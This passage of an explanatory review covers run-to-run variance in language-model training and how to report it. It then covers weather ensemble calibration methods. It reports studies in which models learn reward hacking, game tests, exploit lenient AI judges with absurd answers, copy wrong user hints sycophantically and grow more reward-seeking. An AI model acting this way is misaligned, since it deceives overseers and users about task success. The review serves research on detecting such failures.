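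In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) came closer to the question of underspecification. They asked whether a model could learn the same risky financial advice equally well without becoming broadly misaligned. If such a solution existed and was easy to reach, some runs might find it by chance.

They trained a 32-billion-weight model with several learning-rate schedules, which control how the size of each adjustment changes during training. They then searched for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and better alignment scores than the other. The largest such difference was small, and it shrank steadily as they collected more responses. We would expect this from measurement noise, because the largest of many noisy differences is always above zero and shrinks as the noise does.

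In these runs, broad misalignment mostly rose as training loss fell. This is some evidence that the fine-tuning data largely determine the outcome, at least for one model and one dataset. But changing the schedule may not be a good way to reach different solutions, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their runs may all have reached the same one.

The broadest comparison uses only one seed. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) introduced a benchmark called EMERGE and applied it to 8 models fine-tuned on 13 datasets, or 104 combinations. For each of eight behaviours, they measured how far fine-tuning moved the model from its original rate towards 100%. A rise from 20% to 60%, for example, covers half of the remaining distance and scores 0.5. They averaged these scores to rank the models.

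Domingues and colleagues state that their confidence intervals cover only the choice of test items and omit variation between training seeds. This omission matters more when the scores are close. Ministral-3-14B scored 0.565 and Llama-3.3-70B came second with 0.306. Each score is an average over 13 fine-tuned models, which partly cancels chance variation, so the standard deviation between seeds for a single fine-tuned model would have to be about 0.34 before this gap could plausibly be luck. For the gap between Qwen3-8B (0.236) and Gemma-3-12B (0.220), a standard deviation of only 0.02 would be enough. The benchmark treats both gaps as real differences because the intervals don't overlap, but without more seeds we can rely only on the first.

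They also fine-tuned most models on matched harmless data with the same seed, and argue that training randomness therefore can't explain the difference between the two. But a shared seed only gives both runs the same starting values. Their weights move apart as soon as the training data differ, so chance can still affect the two runs differently. A better argument is that the harmless versions showed almost no misalignment across many models and datasets, which would be very unlikely if chance caused the effect.

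### How chance enters reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, so early luck can affect what it learns later. A widely used method called GRPO works like this:

1. The model writes a group of attempts at the same task, and each attempt gets a reward.
2. Training compares each reward with the group's average. It makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely and attempts with below-average rewards less likely. If all attempts get the same reward, the group has no effect.
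3. The model writes its next attempts with the new weights, so behaviour that earned a high reward appears more often and has more chances to earn reward again.

Suppose a model uses a loophole in 1% of its attempts, and each training step has 64 attempts. The chance that none of the 64 uses the loophole is $0.99^{64}$, or 53%. Two runs start from this model. In the first, an attempt happens to use the loophole and succeeds, and the update raises the rate of loophole use to 2%. In the second, no attempt uses it, and rewards for ordinary solutions push the rate down to 0.9%. On the next step, the first run has a 73% chance of trying the loophole at least once, and the second has a 44% chance. One chance success has changed the odds on later steps, a kind of feedback that Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes as "rich-get-richer" dynamics.

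### An equation for how a behaviour grows

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives an equation for this growth. It uses *trait* to mean any measurable property of a response. Let $s$ be 1 if a response shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't, so the average of $s$ is $p$, the share of responses that show the trait. Let $\omega$ be a response's probability after a training step divided by its probability before it. If a response becomes 20% more likely, its $\omega$ is 1.2.

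The new share is the average of $\omega s$ over the old responses, since each response now counts $\omega$ times as much as before. The average of $\omega$ alone has to be 1, because all the probabilities still add up to 1. The change in the share is therefore

$$\Delta p = \mathrm{E}[\omega s] - \mathrm{E}[s] = \mathrm{E}[\omega s] - \mathrm{E}[\omega]\,\mathrm{E}[s] = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

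A trait spreads if training tends to make the responses that show it more likely. Biologists call this the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes a population.

For a trait that is either present or absent, the covariance has a simpler form. If $\bar\omega_1$ is the average $\omega$ of responses with the trait and $\bar\omega_0$ is the average of those without it, then

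$$\Delta p = p(1-p)(\bar\omega_1 - \bar\omega_0)$$

For example, suppose 10% of responses show a trait, and one step makes these responses 18% more likely on average and the others 2% less likely. The share then grows by $0.1 \times 0.9 \times (1.18 - 0.98) = 0.018$, from 10% to 11.8%.

The factor $p(1-p)$ makes growth slow at first, fastest when half the responses show the trait, and slow again near the end. If the ratio of 1.18 to 0.98 stays the same at every step, two runs that start with shares of 1% and 2% develop as follows:

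| Training step | Run starting at 1% | Run starting at 2% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2% | 1 point |
| 10 | 6% | 12% | 6 points |
| 20 | 29% | 46% | 16 points |
| 30 | 73% | 84% | 12 points |
| 40 | 94% | 97% | 3 points |

The second run is only about four steps ahead throughout. A developer who tested both runs would find a large difference between them at step 20 and almost none at step 40. The variance between runs of such a recipe therefore depends heavily on when training stops.

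These smooth curves leave out the luck in the earlier example. The Price equation is exact for any single run because $\omega$ includes the effects of chance on that run, but the table assumes that the trait has the same advantage at every step. Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi similarly note that related equations for groups of learning agents describe overall trends by averaging out the randomness. Both runs eventually reach nearly 100% under the averaged equation, but in a real run a rare behaviour can die out before it earns a reward.

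### When a rare behaviour takes off

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied this with small language models that they trained from scratch on text puzzles. In a typical puzzle, a key opens a locked chest 80% of the time. In a few puzzles the lock has changed, so the key never works and the model has to use a hammer. A failed attempt looks the same in both cases. If 5% of locks have changed, then after two failures with the key the probability of a changed lock is

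$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.2^2} \approx 57\%$$

and the hammer is the better choice. The researchers controlled how often the pretraining text showed a player making this switch. They then applied reinforcement learning and checked whether the model learned to switch.

When the switch appeared often enough in the pretraining text, most runs learned it. When it was very rare, reinforcement learning made it rarer still, because the model kept earning rewards with the key and almost never tried the hammer. At frequencies in between, runs with the same settings could differ, and nearly all learned the switch either for every type of obstacle or for none.

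They could predict the odds of success before training. A group of attempts can teach the model to switch only if at least one attempt switches and wins. If $w_j$ is the chance that a single attempt at problem $j$ does so, and each group has $N$ attempts, the expected number of useful groups in the whole run is

$$\sum_j \big[1 - (1 - w_j)^N\big]$$

Across 400 runs, about one in ten learned to switch when this number was 10, half when it was 35, and nine in ten when it was 80.

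The formula explains why, with a fixed total of 102,400 attempts, 9 of 10 runs learned to switch when the attempts came in groups of 4 or 16, but only 1 of 10 did with groups of 256. Larger groups mean fewer problems, and a second success in the same group adds little. Groups of 256 leave only 400 problems. If 5% of locks have changed, only about 20 of those problems can reward the hammer at all, well short of 35.

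The count also worked for a switch so rare that no run learned it with the usual amount of training. The formula predicted that 15.1 of 20 runs would learn it with four to eight times as much training, and 15 did.

Runs vary most when the expected count is in the middle of this range. Near 35, each run has a roughly even chance of producing the behaviour. A recipe with an expected count far below 10 almost never produces it, and one far above 80 almost always does, so a second run will probably resemble the first. The switch in these puzzles was useful, but the same mechanism would reinforce exploiting a loophole in a checking program.

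The number 35 may not apply elsewhere, because the models had at most 85 million weights, and changing the learning rate, the optimizer or the model's size moved the threshold. But the same quantity was the one to count in all these settings.

### Sycophancy that depends on the seed

Soubki and colleagues trained a language model with half a billion weights on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint from the user, such as "My guess is B." The model earned a reward for the correct answer, whether or not it matched the hint. The researchers varied how often the hints were right and trained three runs for each setting.

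They then measured sycophancy on 512 questions, asking each one twice with a different wrong hint each time. The score is the rate at which the model chose a wrong option when the hint suggested it, minus the rate at which it chose that same option when the hint suggested another. A model that ignores hints scores 0, and one that always copies them scores 1.

| Share of training hints that were right | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong hint |
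|---|---|
| No hints, 10% or 25% | 0 of 3 in each setting |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

A developer who trained only one model with hints that were right 75% of the time could have concluded either that the recipe produces severe sycophancy or that it doesn't.

The model could earn rewards by doing the arithmetic or by copying the hint. Copying is easy and earns a high reward when most hints are right, but arithmetic earns a higher one once the model has learned it. Models trained without hints eventually answered 99% of questions correctly. A plausible explanation for the split is that in some runs the model learned to copy before it learned to calculate, and training then put little pressure on it to change.

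Three runs per setting are too few to tell whether the true rate is nearer one in three or two in three. The seed also determined more than usual, because it selected the training questions and hints. Copying a hint that is usually right earns rewards, so the sycophancy in this example may be closer to an ordinary shortcut than to the trait Soubki and colleagues describe, which spreads without being rewarded.

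### Predicting which traits will grow

In this experiment, the Price equation reproduced the average change in sycophancy to within 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1. This accuracy doesn't help much with prediction, because calculating $\omega$ requires the checkpoint from *after* each training step. Soubki and colleagues say the equation accounts for changes rather than forecasting them.

They did find a partial way to forecast. Before training another small model on mathematics problems, they selected 15 features, or patterns of activity inside the network. Five were most active in correct responses, five in wrong ones, and five had no clear relationship with correctness. During training, the first five generally became more active, the second five less active, and the rest stayed near their starting levels. So the correlation between a trait and reward in the starting model can indicate which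 way the trait will move, though not how far.

Even the direction can be wrong for features inside the network, because training can change how strongly a feature responds to the same text. The full Price equation has a second term for this:

$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathrm{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

Here $T$ is the average level of the trait and $\Delta s$ is the change in the score of a fixed response. In the first experiment, the researchers froze the part of the network where they measured the features, so the second term was zero. When they let the whole network change, one feature that had correlated with correct answers became less active over the first three updates in all three runs. The first term raised its average level by about 0.10, but the second lowered it by about 0.15. The second term doesn't arise for traits that an evaluator can judge from the text alone, such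 as whether a response follows a wrong hint.

Another prediction is that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. A reward-seeking model works out what will earn a high reward and does that, whatever its users want. *Physics of RL* argues for this prediction with a mathematical toy model. Reasoning about the reward can help in every environment, so training can reinforce it more widely than a trick that works in only one. In the toy model, enough diversity lets reward-seeking dominate after training even if it is very rare at the start, though the rarer it is, the more diversity this takes.

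If this is right, diversity could also make runs more alike in this respect. A general strategy can succeed in every environment, so it is less likely to die out through bad luck in a few of them. Nobody can confirm this from a toy model, and testing it would require several full runs at each level of diversity.

### Reward hacking and deception

Experiments that repeat reinforcement learning on a language model with several seeds and then measure reward hacking or deception seem very rare. The sycophancy experiment is the closest, with three short runs of a tiny model per setting. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze experiments include over 1,000 runs, but the agents are small networks that choose between coloured shapes.

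Research on the largest models usually follows a single run. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tested four checkpoints from one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Later checkpoints were more inclined to do what they believed their grader wanted. This is good evidence that reward-seeking increased during this run, but it doesn't show whether another run would have reached the same level, or reached it at the same point in training.

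Cost is an obvious reason for the lack of repeated runs. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes four weeks of reinforcement learning for the 501-billion-weight model, using about 10,500 GPUs and over 100 million attempts.

Larger training runs might reduce some of the variation. In 100 million attempts, a trick that succeeds once in a million tries would succeed about 100 times even if training hadn't yet made it more common. If the threshold from the puzzle experiments were roughly right for such a model, most runs would pick up that trick, and chance would mainly affect whether they picked up much rarer ones. But the successes would be scattered over many tasks, and the model might not learn them as a single trick. The first loophole it found could also affect which others it tried later. The puzzle models had only one new behaviour to discover, so those experiments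 can't show how much early discoveries would change a large run.

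## Outcomes that split into groups, and rare bad runs

If chance early in training decides whether a run picks up a behaviour, the finished models may fall into two groups, those with the behaviour and those without it, rather than spread evenly around an average.

Suppose a company trains ten models with one recipe. Eight of them cheat on 1% of programming tasks, and two cheat on 40%. The mean is 8.8%, but no model cheats at close to that rate. The standard deviation is 16.4 points, so "8.8% plus or minus 16.4" covers −7.6% to 25.2%. That range includes impossible rates below zero and leaves out both bad models.

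The mean is a fair estimate of how often a new model would cheat, averaged over random seeds. But the company will deploy only one model, which will probably cheat on either about 1% of tasks or about 40%. Because the models differ, the company could test each one and discard those that cheat often. If all ten cheated on 9% of tasks, it would have to change the training recipe instead.

With only a few runs, the company may miss the split. If one run in five is bad, three runs will all be clean 51% of the time, and the company will then report a mean of 1% with almost no spread.

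### Skills that a run either learns or doesn't

The best evidence for such splits comes from research on capabilities. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add long numbers, with 200 seeds at each model size. They trained the models on numbers with up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that could usually add the longer numbers and one that usually couldn't.

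Model size mainly changed the odds that a run would end up in the better group. None of the runs with the smallest models succeeded. Above a minimum size, some runs did, and the share that succeeded rose gradually with size. A researcher who trained only one model per size could instead see a sudden breakthrough at the first size where the run happened to succeed.

The mean can mislead even about the direction of a trend. In models trained to count instead of add, average accuracy first fell and then rose as the networks got wider. The average fell at first because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving.

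Strict scoring can create groups that aren't there. If a model gets each digit right 99% of the time, it gets a whole 40-digit answer right 67% of the time (assuming independent errors). At 90% per digit, that falls to 1.5%. Zhao and colleagues therefore also scored each answer by the model's largest loss on any one token, which changes smoothly as the model improves, and they still found two groups.

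They found the same pattern in a language model with half a billion weights. They replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights, then continued training on news articles mixed with multiple-choice questions from MMLU, using 80 seeds for each mixture. When questions made up 10% of the data, one group of models scored near 0% because they didn't answer in the required format, and the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from random guessing. When questions made up more than 20%, all 80 models learned the format. The distribution of MMLU loss across seeds also had more than one peak (p < 0.001), but the distribution of training loss had a single smooth peak, so a developer who watched only the training loss would not have noticed the groups.

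Larger models don't always agree more. In another experiment, models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fit two rules: move the main auxiliary verb to the front, which is correct English, or move whichever auxiliary comes first. Most models with three layers scored around 70% on sentences that distinguish the rules, so they followed neither consistently. With six layers, most models scored 100% and some scored 0%. This result is the most relevant to alignment because the training examples didn't determine which rule to learn, and the more capable models each followed one consistently.

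### When a run learns the skill

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for what changes inside a model when it learns a skill. They used ten pretraining seeds at each of the five sizes that van der Wal and colleagues studied. In one task, the model had to continue a sequence of numbers that had begun to repeat. All ten models learned this at the two largest sizes, but at smaller sizes some never did. The models that learned it did so abruptly, each at a different point in training, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

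The jump came when some of the model's attention heads, which select the earlier tokens to use, learned to select the right ones. To test whether this caused the jump, the researchers copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the first checkpoint with the skill into the checkpoint just before it, leaving everything else unchanged. This recovered most of the missing performance, so the rest of the network must have been nearly ready to perform the task. The models all had under a billion weights and the tasks were simple, so the explanation may not extend to more complex skills.

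If runs learn a skill at random times, some of the runs that failed might have learned it with further training.

### Two collapses in four runs

Reinforcement learning can split runs in the same way. In *When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?*, Pant, Tonmoy and Fu (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on arithmetic puzzles. They compared plain GRPO with two curricula that move from easy puzzles to hard ones, one on a fixed schedule and one that adapts to the model's progress.

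| Accuracy (%) | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Seed 1 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 43.2 | 47.0 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 26.4 |
| Fixed curriculum | 44.5 | 41.9 | 19.2 | 34.3 | 35.0 |
| Adaptive curriculum | 45.8 | 58.9 | 25.1 | 39.9 | 42.4 |

Two of the four plain GRPO runs collapsed, and Pant and colleagues warn that the mean of 26.4% should be read with this in mind. The fixed curriculum's mean puzzle score was 8.6 points higher, but the whole gain comes from the two seeds where plain GRPO collapsed. On the two seeds where plain GRPO worked, it averaged 45.1% and the fixed curriculum 43.2%.

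The curriculum may therefore prevent collapses without otherwise helping, but four seeds per method are too few to establish that either. Two of the four plain runs collapsed and none of the four curriculum runs did, a difference that could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.43). The 95% interval for the share of plain runs that collapse is 7% to 93%.

### Would alignment properties split too?

These experiments measured capabilities. They don't show that honesty or refusals split in the same way.

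Training runs would split into two groups on an alignment property if the behaviour took over quickly compared with how much its starting time varied between runs, and if training ended when it had started in only some of them. For example, suppose cheating takes over a model within 20 steps, but starts anywhere between step 80 and step 160. A developer who stops at step 120 will find that most models cheat almost always or almost never. If cheating grew slowly instead, the models would have a continuous range of cheating rates.

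Reward hacking seems to meet these conditions in some settings. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) repeated reinforcement learning on programming tasks ten times for each of eight recipes. They recorded the *onset*, the first step at which at least half of the responses exploited a loophole. Rare hacks could spread rapidly, and the onset varied so much between runs that the median from five runs differed from the median from the other five by about 24% on average.

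Some training runs may never learn to game their tests. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a model with ten seeds, which mainly changed the data order. 60% of the runs learned to game the tests on an easier set of programming problems, and all of them did on a harder set. Doubling the length of training on the easier set made little difference, which suggests that the remaining runs weren't just slower to learn.

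Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied what it takes for a hack to start. They trained a small model on mathematics problems with an AI judge as the only source of reward. Some judges accepted absurd answers, such as a lone curly bracket. The model almost never produced these on its own, so the researchers first planted them in its fine-tuning data. The expected number of rewarded hacks per training step is then

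$$N \times \hat p \times \text{FPR}$$

where $N$ is the number of responses per step, $\hat p$ is the share of responses that use the trick, and FPR is the share of those that the judge wrongly accepts. The trick with the highest expected number was the first to take off in all 12 main runs where the model exploited the judge. It had earned 234 to 804 rewards by then.

All 12 were among the 21 runs on hard problems with planted tricks, and none of the runs on easy problems was exploited. On a hard problem, a successful trick is often the only rewarded attempt in its group, so GRPO reinforces it strongly. The variation among these 21 runs isn't due to luck alone, because they used seven different judges and each seed also changed how often each trick appeared in the fine-tuning data.

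Some evidence points the other way. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute fine-tuned four models on documents describing loopholes, then applied reinforcement learning with two seeds each. Two models learned to hack with both seeds, and the other two with neither. The misalignment that followed differed between seeds only in degree, for example 65% against 39% on one test of the smaller Olmo 3 model.

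However, agreement between two seeds is weak evidence. If one run in five behaved differently, two seeds would agree 68% of the time, and all four pairs would agree 21% of the time. Disagreement can also be weak evidence, as with the models that Schreiber and Goldstein found significantly misaligned on only one of two seeds.

Refusals of ordinary harmful requests are probably less likely to split than reward hacking, because no run has to discover refusing by luck.

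### One bad run among ten

Sometimes the smaller group is a single run, like the one unusual maze agent among 512, or just a few, like the two unstable pretraining runs among 50. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) give an example with reward hacking in *Wrong the Same Way*. They trained a tiny transformer to multiply single digits, using a checker that accepted the right answer and one particular wrong answer to every problem. They then measured the share of rewarded answers that were wrong. It ended between 0.02 and 0.22 for nine of the ten seeds, and at 0.56 for the tenth.

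The share before reinforcement learning was about 0.13. The mean afterwards was 0.16, which suggests that training slightly increased hacking, but the median was 0.11, which suggests a slight decrease. One run accounts for the difference between the mean and the median. The researchers calculated the exact probability of each of the model's 100 possible answers, so that run isn't a measurement error.

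Discarding such a run as an outlier would be a mistake, because a rare failure under one recipe may be the normal result of a slightly different one. When the researchers tripled the learning rate, hacking increased in all ten runs, by 0.60 on average.

### What a set of clean runs can rule out

Suppose a developer trains several models and finds nothing wrong with any of them. Let $q$ be the share of bad runs that the recipe would produce in the long run. Each run is clean with probability $1-q$, so $n$ independent runs are all clean with probability $(1-q)^n$. A large $q$ makes this result unlikely. The 95% upper bound is the value of $q$ at which it would happen only 5% of the time:

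$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the share of bad runs | Upper bound if tests catch only half of bad runs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | none |
| 5 | 45% | 90% |
| 10 | 26% | 52% |
| 20 | 14% | 28% |
| 59 | just under 5% | 10% |
| 299 | 1% | 2% |

After three clean runs, the developer can't rule out at this level of confidence that as many as 63% of runs are bad. This figure is an upper bound, not an estimate of the share of bad runs. For large $n$ the bound is close to $3/n$, so halving it takes about twice as many runs.

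The calculation assumes the runs are independent draws from the same recipe. If a developer fine-tunes one base model 59 times, the bound applies only to fine-tuning runs from that base model, not to other pretraining runs. Fifty-nine runs of a small model also don't bound the share for a large one. The developer has to count every run, including any they stopped early because something looked wrong.

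The most demanding assumption is that the developer would recognize a bad run. If the tests catch a bad run with probability $d$, a run looks clean with probability $1-dq$, and the bound becomes

$$q = \frac{1 - 0.05^{1/n}}{d}$$

The last column of the table uses $d = 0.5$. With three runs, the formula gives more than 100%, so the developer can't rule out any share.

Detection can fail because the test is too small. A model that misbehaves on 1% of prompts will pass a test of 100 independent prompts 37% of the time, which can be fixed by using more prompts. But if bad runs misbehave only in situations that the tests don't include, $d$ is 0 and no number of runs gives a bound.

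### What to report instead of a mean and a spread

The simplest improvement is to show every run as a point, as the charts in *Wrong the Same Way* do. Ten points take up little space and let readers see a split or an outlier. Readers should be cautious about inferring two groups from so few points, though. Zhao and colleagues had 80 runs when they tested for more than one peak.

A developer should also report the worst run, along with the number of runs, because the worst of 50 will usually look worse than the worst of five even if the recipe is the same. If measurement noise is large, the worst score is probably exaggerated, since the run that scores worst tends to have had bad luck in the test. Retesting that checkpoint on new responses gives a fairer figure.

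The share of runs above a threshold estimates how likely a new run is to be bad, which the mean obscures. In the example of the ten programming models, two cheat on more than 5% of tasks. The exact 95% interval for that share is 3% to 56%, so the developer knows that bad runs occur but has little idea how often.

The developer should choose the threshold before looking at the results, because otherwise they could set it just above the worst run's rate. When runs form two well-separated groups, the exact threshold hardly matters. Here, any threshold between 1% and 40% gives two bad models out of ten. If a small change in the threshold changes the count a lot, the runs probably have a continuous range of rates, and the individual rates are more informative than the share of bad runs.

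## How weather forecasters build an ensemble and test it

Large weather centres run ensembles of forecasts because a single forecast doesn't indicate how wrong it might be. They can compare every ensemble with the weather that follows, so they have been able to develop tests of whether an ensemble's spread is a good guide to its error.

### Why one forecast wasn't enough

A computer forecast starts from the *analysis*, an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere that combines new observations with an earlier forecast. A model of atmospheric physics then steps this state forward in time. The analysis always contains errors. In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published a simple model in which tiny errors in the starting state grow until the forecast is useless. Experiments with larger models in the 1960s put the limit for predicting a single outcome at about two weeks (Palmer, 2018,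 *The ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System*).

That limit is only an average, because the speed at which an error grows depends on the state of the atmosphere. Error growth in the rule $x_{\text{new}} = 4x(1-x)$ likewise depends on $x$. If $x$ is 0.1, an error of 0.001 grows to 0.0032 in one step, but if $x$ is 0.45, the same error shrinks to 0.0004. From some starting states of the atmosphere, errors grow fast enough to ruin a forecast within days or even hours. Palmer's example is the storm of October 1987, which struck southern England with hurricane-force gusts after forecasters had failed to predict it.

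Some meteorologists had doubted single forecasts much earlier. *Roots of ensemble forecasting* (Lewis, 2005) traces these doubts to Eric Eady in the early 1950s, when computer forecasts were having their first successes. In 1969 Edward Epstein proposed forecasting the mean of every model variable and all the variances and covariances, as *Edward Epstein's Stochastic-Dynamic Approach to Ensemble Weather Prediction* (Lewis, 2014) describes. But the method is impractical for all but very small models (Du, 1997), because a model with a million variables has about 500 billion variances and covariances.

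An ensemble is an approximation that takes less computation. Forecasters run the ordinary model several times from slightly different starting states and treat the results as a sample of what could happen. Cecil Leith showed in 1974 that the average of such a sample is more accurate than a single forecast.

The UK's Met Office began running a monthly ensemble in November 1985. Palmer, who helped build it, believes it was the first ensemble to produce real-time forecasts. Ensembles for the next few days took longer to gain acceptance. Some people at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) argued that computing time should go towards improving the single forecast until it was no longer occasionally badly wrong. Palmer answered that a better model would still be sensitive to its starting state. ECMWF and the US weather service both made ensembles part of their regular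 forecasts in 1992.

### What forecasters perturb

The 1985 ensemble took its seven members' starting states from seven consecutive analyses, 12 hours apart. This works for forecasting the coming month, but the oldest of 30 such analyses would be two weeks out of date, and so useless for forecasting the next few days.

Adding random noise to the latest analysis didn't work either. The models of the time smoothed out small-scale variations too strongly, so the noise faded instead of growing, which left too little spread among the ensemble's members.

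ECMWF looked for the small changes that would grow fastest. Over a short period, a small change $\delta x$ in the starting state becomes roughly $A\,\delta x$, where the matrix $A$ depends on that day's weather. The changes that grow most are the leading eigenvectors of $A^{\mathsf T}A$, called singular vectors. ECMWF calculated growth over two days and added combinations of these vectors to the analysis. The US service instead used *breeding*, which lets a random perturbation grow in the model, scales it back down, and repeats.

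Even with good starting perturbations, ECMWF's ensemble had somewhat too little spread by day 7 outside the tropics, and far too little by day 3 within them. Larger perturbations would have corrected the spread on day 7 but made it too large on the first days. The spread was too small because the ensemble didn't account for error in the model itself. A weather model can't represent individual clouds or small gusts, so it estimates their overall effect with simplified formulas. In the early ensembles, every member used the same formulas. ECMWF began to multiply their combined effect by a random factor that differs between members. A later version of this scheme improved tropical forecasts by about four days, so a forecast for day 8, for example, became as good as the old one for day 4.

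In 2016 the ECMWF ensemble's spread closely matched its error for a standard measure of the large-scale flow in the northern hemisphere, while the British and American ensembles still had too little spread. Palmer helped design the ECMWF system, so this comparison isn't a neutral choice. But an experiment at ECMWF supports his explanation, because its ensemble also had too little spread when run without singular vectors.

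### Testing the spread against the error

A single forecast can't show whether an ensemble is calibrated. If 20% of the members predict rain and it rains, the ensemble may have been wrong, or it may have been right and the less likely outcome happened. Forecasters therefore check calibration over many pairs of forecasts and outcomes. Among calibrated ensembles, they prefer those whose members are closest together.

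The following invented example has forecasts of temperature (in °C) from three members on four days:

| Day | Members | Mean | Variance of members | Observed | Squared error of mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 12, 14 | 12 | 4 | 15 | 9 |
| 2 | 7, 8, 9 | 8 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 14, 17, 20 | 17 | 9 | 21 | 16 |
| 4 | 11, 13, 15 | 13 | 4 | 12 | 1 |
| Average | | | 4.5 | | 7.5 |

The *spread-error ratio*, which many papers call the spread-skill ratio, compares the last two averages after a correction for the number of members. To derive the correction, suppose that on a given day the $M$ members and the true temperature $y$ are independent draws from one distribution with variance $\sigma^2$. The ensemble mean $\bar x$ is an average of $M$ draws, so its variance is $\sigma^2/M$. The variance of a difference between independent quantities is the sum of their variances, which gives

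$$\mathrm{E}\big[(\bar x - y)^2\big] = \frac{\sigma^2}{M} + \sigma^2 = \frac{M+1}{M}\,\sigma^2$$

The sample variance of the members is

$$s^2 = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(x_i - \bar x)^2$$

and equals $\sigma^2$ on average for any $M$. In a calibrated ensemble, the mean squared error should therefore be $(M+1)/M$ times the average variance of the members. With angle brackets for an average over many forecasts, the ratio is

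$$\text{spread-error ratio} = \sqrt{\frac{M+1}{M}\cdot\frac{\langle s^2\rangle}{\langle(\bar x - y)^2\rangle}}$$

A ratio below 1 suggests too little spread, and a ratio above 1 suggests too much. The four days in the table give a ratio of $\sqrt{(4/3)\times 4.5/7.5}$, or 0.89. Without the correction, it would be 0.77. The correction raises the ratio by 15% for three members, 5% for nine and 1% for 50.

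It follows from the same equation that averaging the members reduces the expected squared error. The error is $2\sigma^2$ for a single member and $1.125\sigma^2$ for the mean of eight, and it cannot fall below $\sigma^2$ however many members are averaged. Leith similarly found that about eight members were enough to get most of the improvement.

A ratio of 1 can mislead because it compares averages. Suppose the true uncertainty has a variance of 4 every day, but the members' variance is 1 on half the days and 7 on the others. The ratio is close to 1 for a large ensemble, although the spread is wrong every day. Calculating the ratio separately for days with small and large spread would reveal the problem.

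Bias and observation errors can also push the ratio below 1, even when the ensemble has enough spread. If a large, otherwise calibrated ensemble with a variance of 4 is always 2 degrees too cold, the bias adds 4 to the mean squared error and the ratio falls to 0.71. The correction is to warm the forecasts by 2 degrees rather than widen their spread. Observation errors also add to the mean squared error, so forecasters subtract their variance from it.

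### Counting where the truth falls

For a *rank histogram*, forecasters sort the members from lowest to highest and record where the observation falls among them. With $M$ members there are $M+1$ positions, from below the lowest member to above the highest. If the observation behaves like one more member, it is equally likely to fall in any of these positions, so after many forecasts the histogram should be flat.

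In the four-day example, the observations fall in positions 4, 1, 4 and 2, so three of the four are outside the range of the members. Even a calibrated ensemble of three members should miss the observation half the time. With $M$ members, the expected share of misses is $2/(M+1)$, or about 4% for 50 members.

A U-shaped histogram, with too many observations in the outermost positions, suggests the spread is too small. A dome, with too many observations near the middle, suggests the spread is too large. A slope suggests a bias. For example, if the forecasts are usually too cold, too many observations fall in the highest positions.

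Each of these shapes can have more than one cause, as Hamill (2001) warned in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts*. If an ensemble is too warm in some weather conditions and too cold in others, the two slopes add up to a U even if the spread is right. Hamill also showed that an unreliable ensemble can produce a flat histogram. Suppose a histogram combines three periods, one with forecasts that are too warm, one too cold, and one too spread out. The first two together produce a U and the third produces a dome, and the two shapes can cancel out. Making a separate histogram for each kind of weather helps to avoid this.

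Chance also affects the histogram's shape. With nine members and 1,000 independent forecasts, each of the ten positions should get about 100 observations, with a standard deviation of 9.5. With only 50 forecasts, each should get about five, with a standard deviation of 2.1, so even a perfect ensemble's histogram will look uneven.

Consecutive days make this worse because their weather is similar. Marzban, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Effect of Correlations on Rank Histograms*, simulated 1,000 consecutive forecasts in which the members and the observations had the same distribution, but each day resembled the one before. One of the histograms sloped so clearly that a forecaster would have concluded the ensemble was biased. They picked this example because it was extreme, and the histograms from 20 simulations together were consistent with a flat shape. For real forecasts, they suggest resampling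 whole seasons instead of single days to show how much each bar could vary.

### Checking probabilities

Many users only want to know how likely an event is. The simplest estimate is the fraction of ensemble members in which it happens, so if 30 of 50 members have more than 1 cm of rain, the estimated probability of that much rain is 60%. To check such estimates, forecasters group days by their stated probability and calculate how often the event happened in each group. A *reliability diagram* plots this frequency against the stated probability. A point lies on the diagonal if the two are equal, for example if more than 1 cm of rain fell on 60% of the days with a 60% forecast.

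The *Brier score* measures the accuracy of the probabilities in a single number. If $p_t$ is the stated probability on day $t$, and $o_t$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, then over $T$ days

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(p_t - o_t)^2$$

Lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it doesn't.

Suppose it rains on 30 of 100 days, and compare three forecasters:

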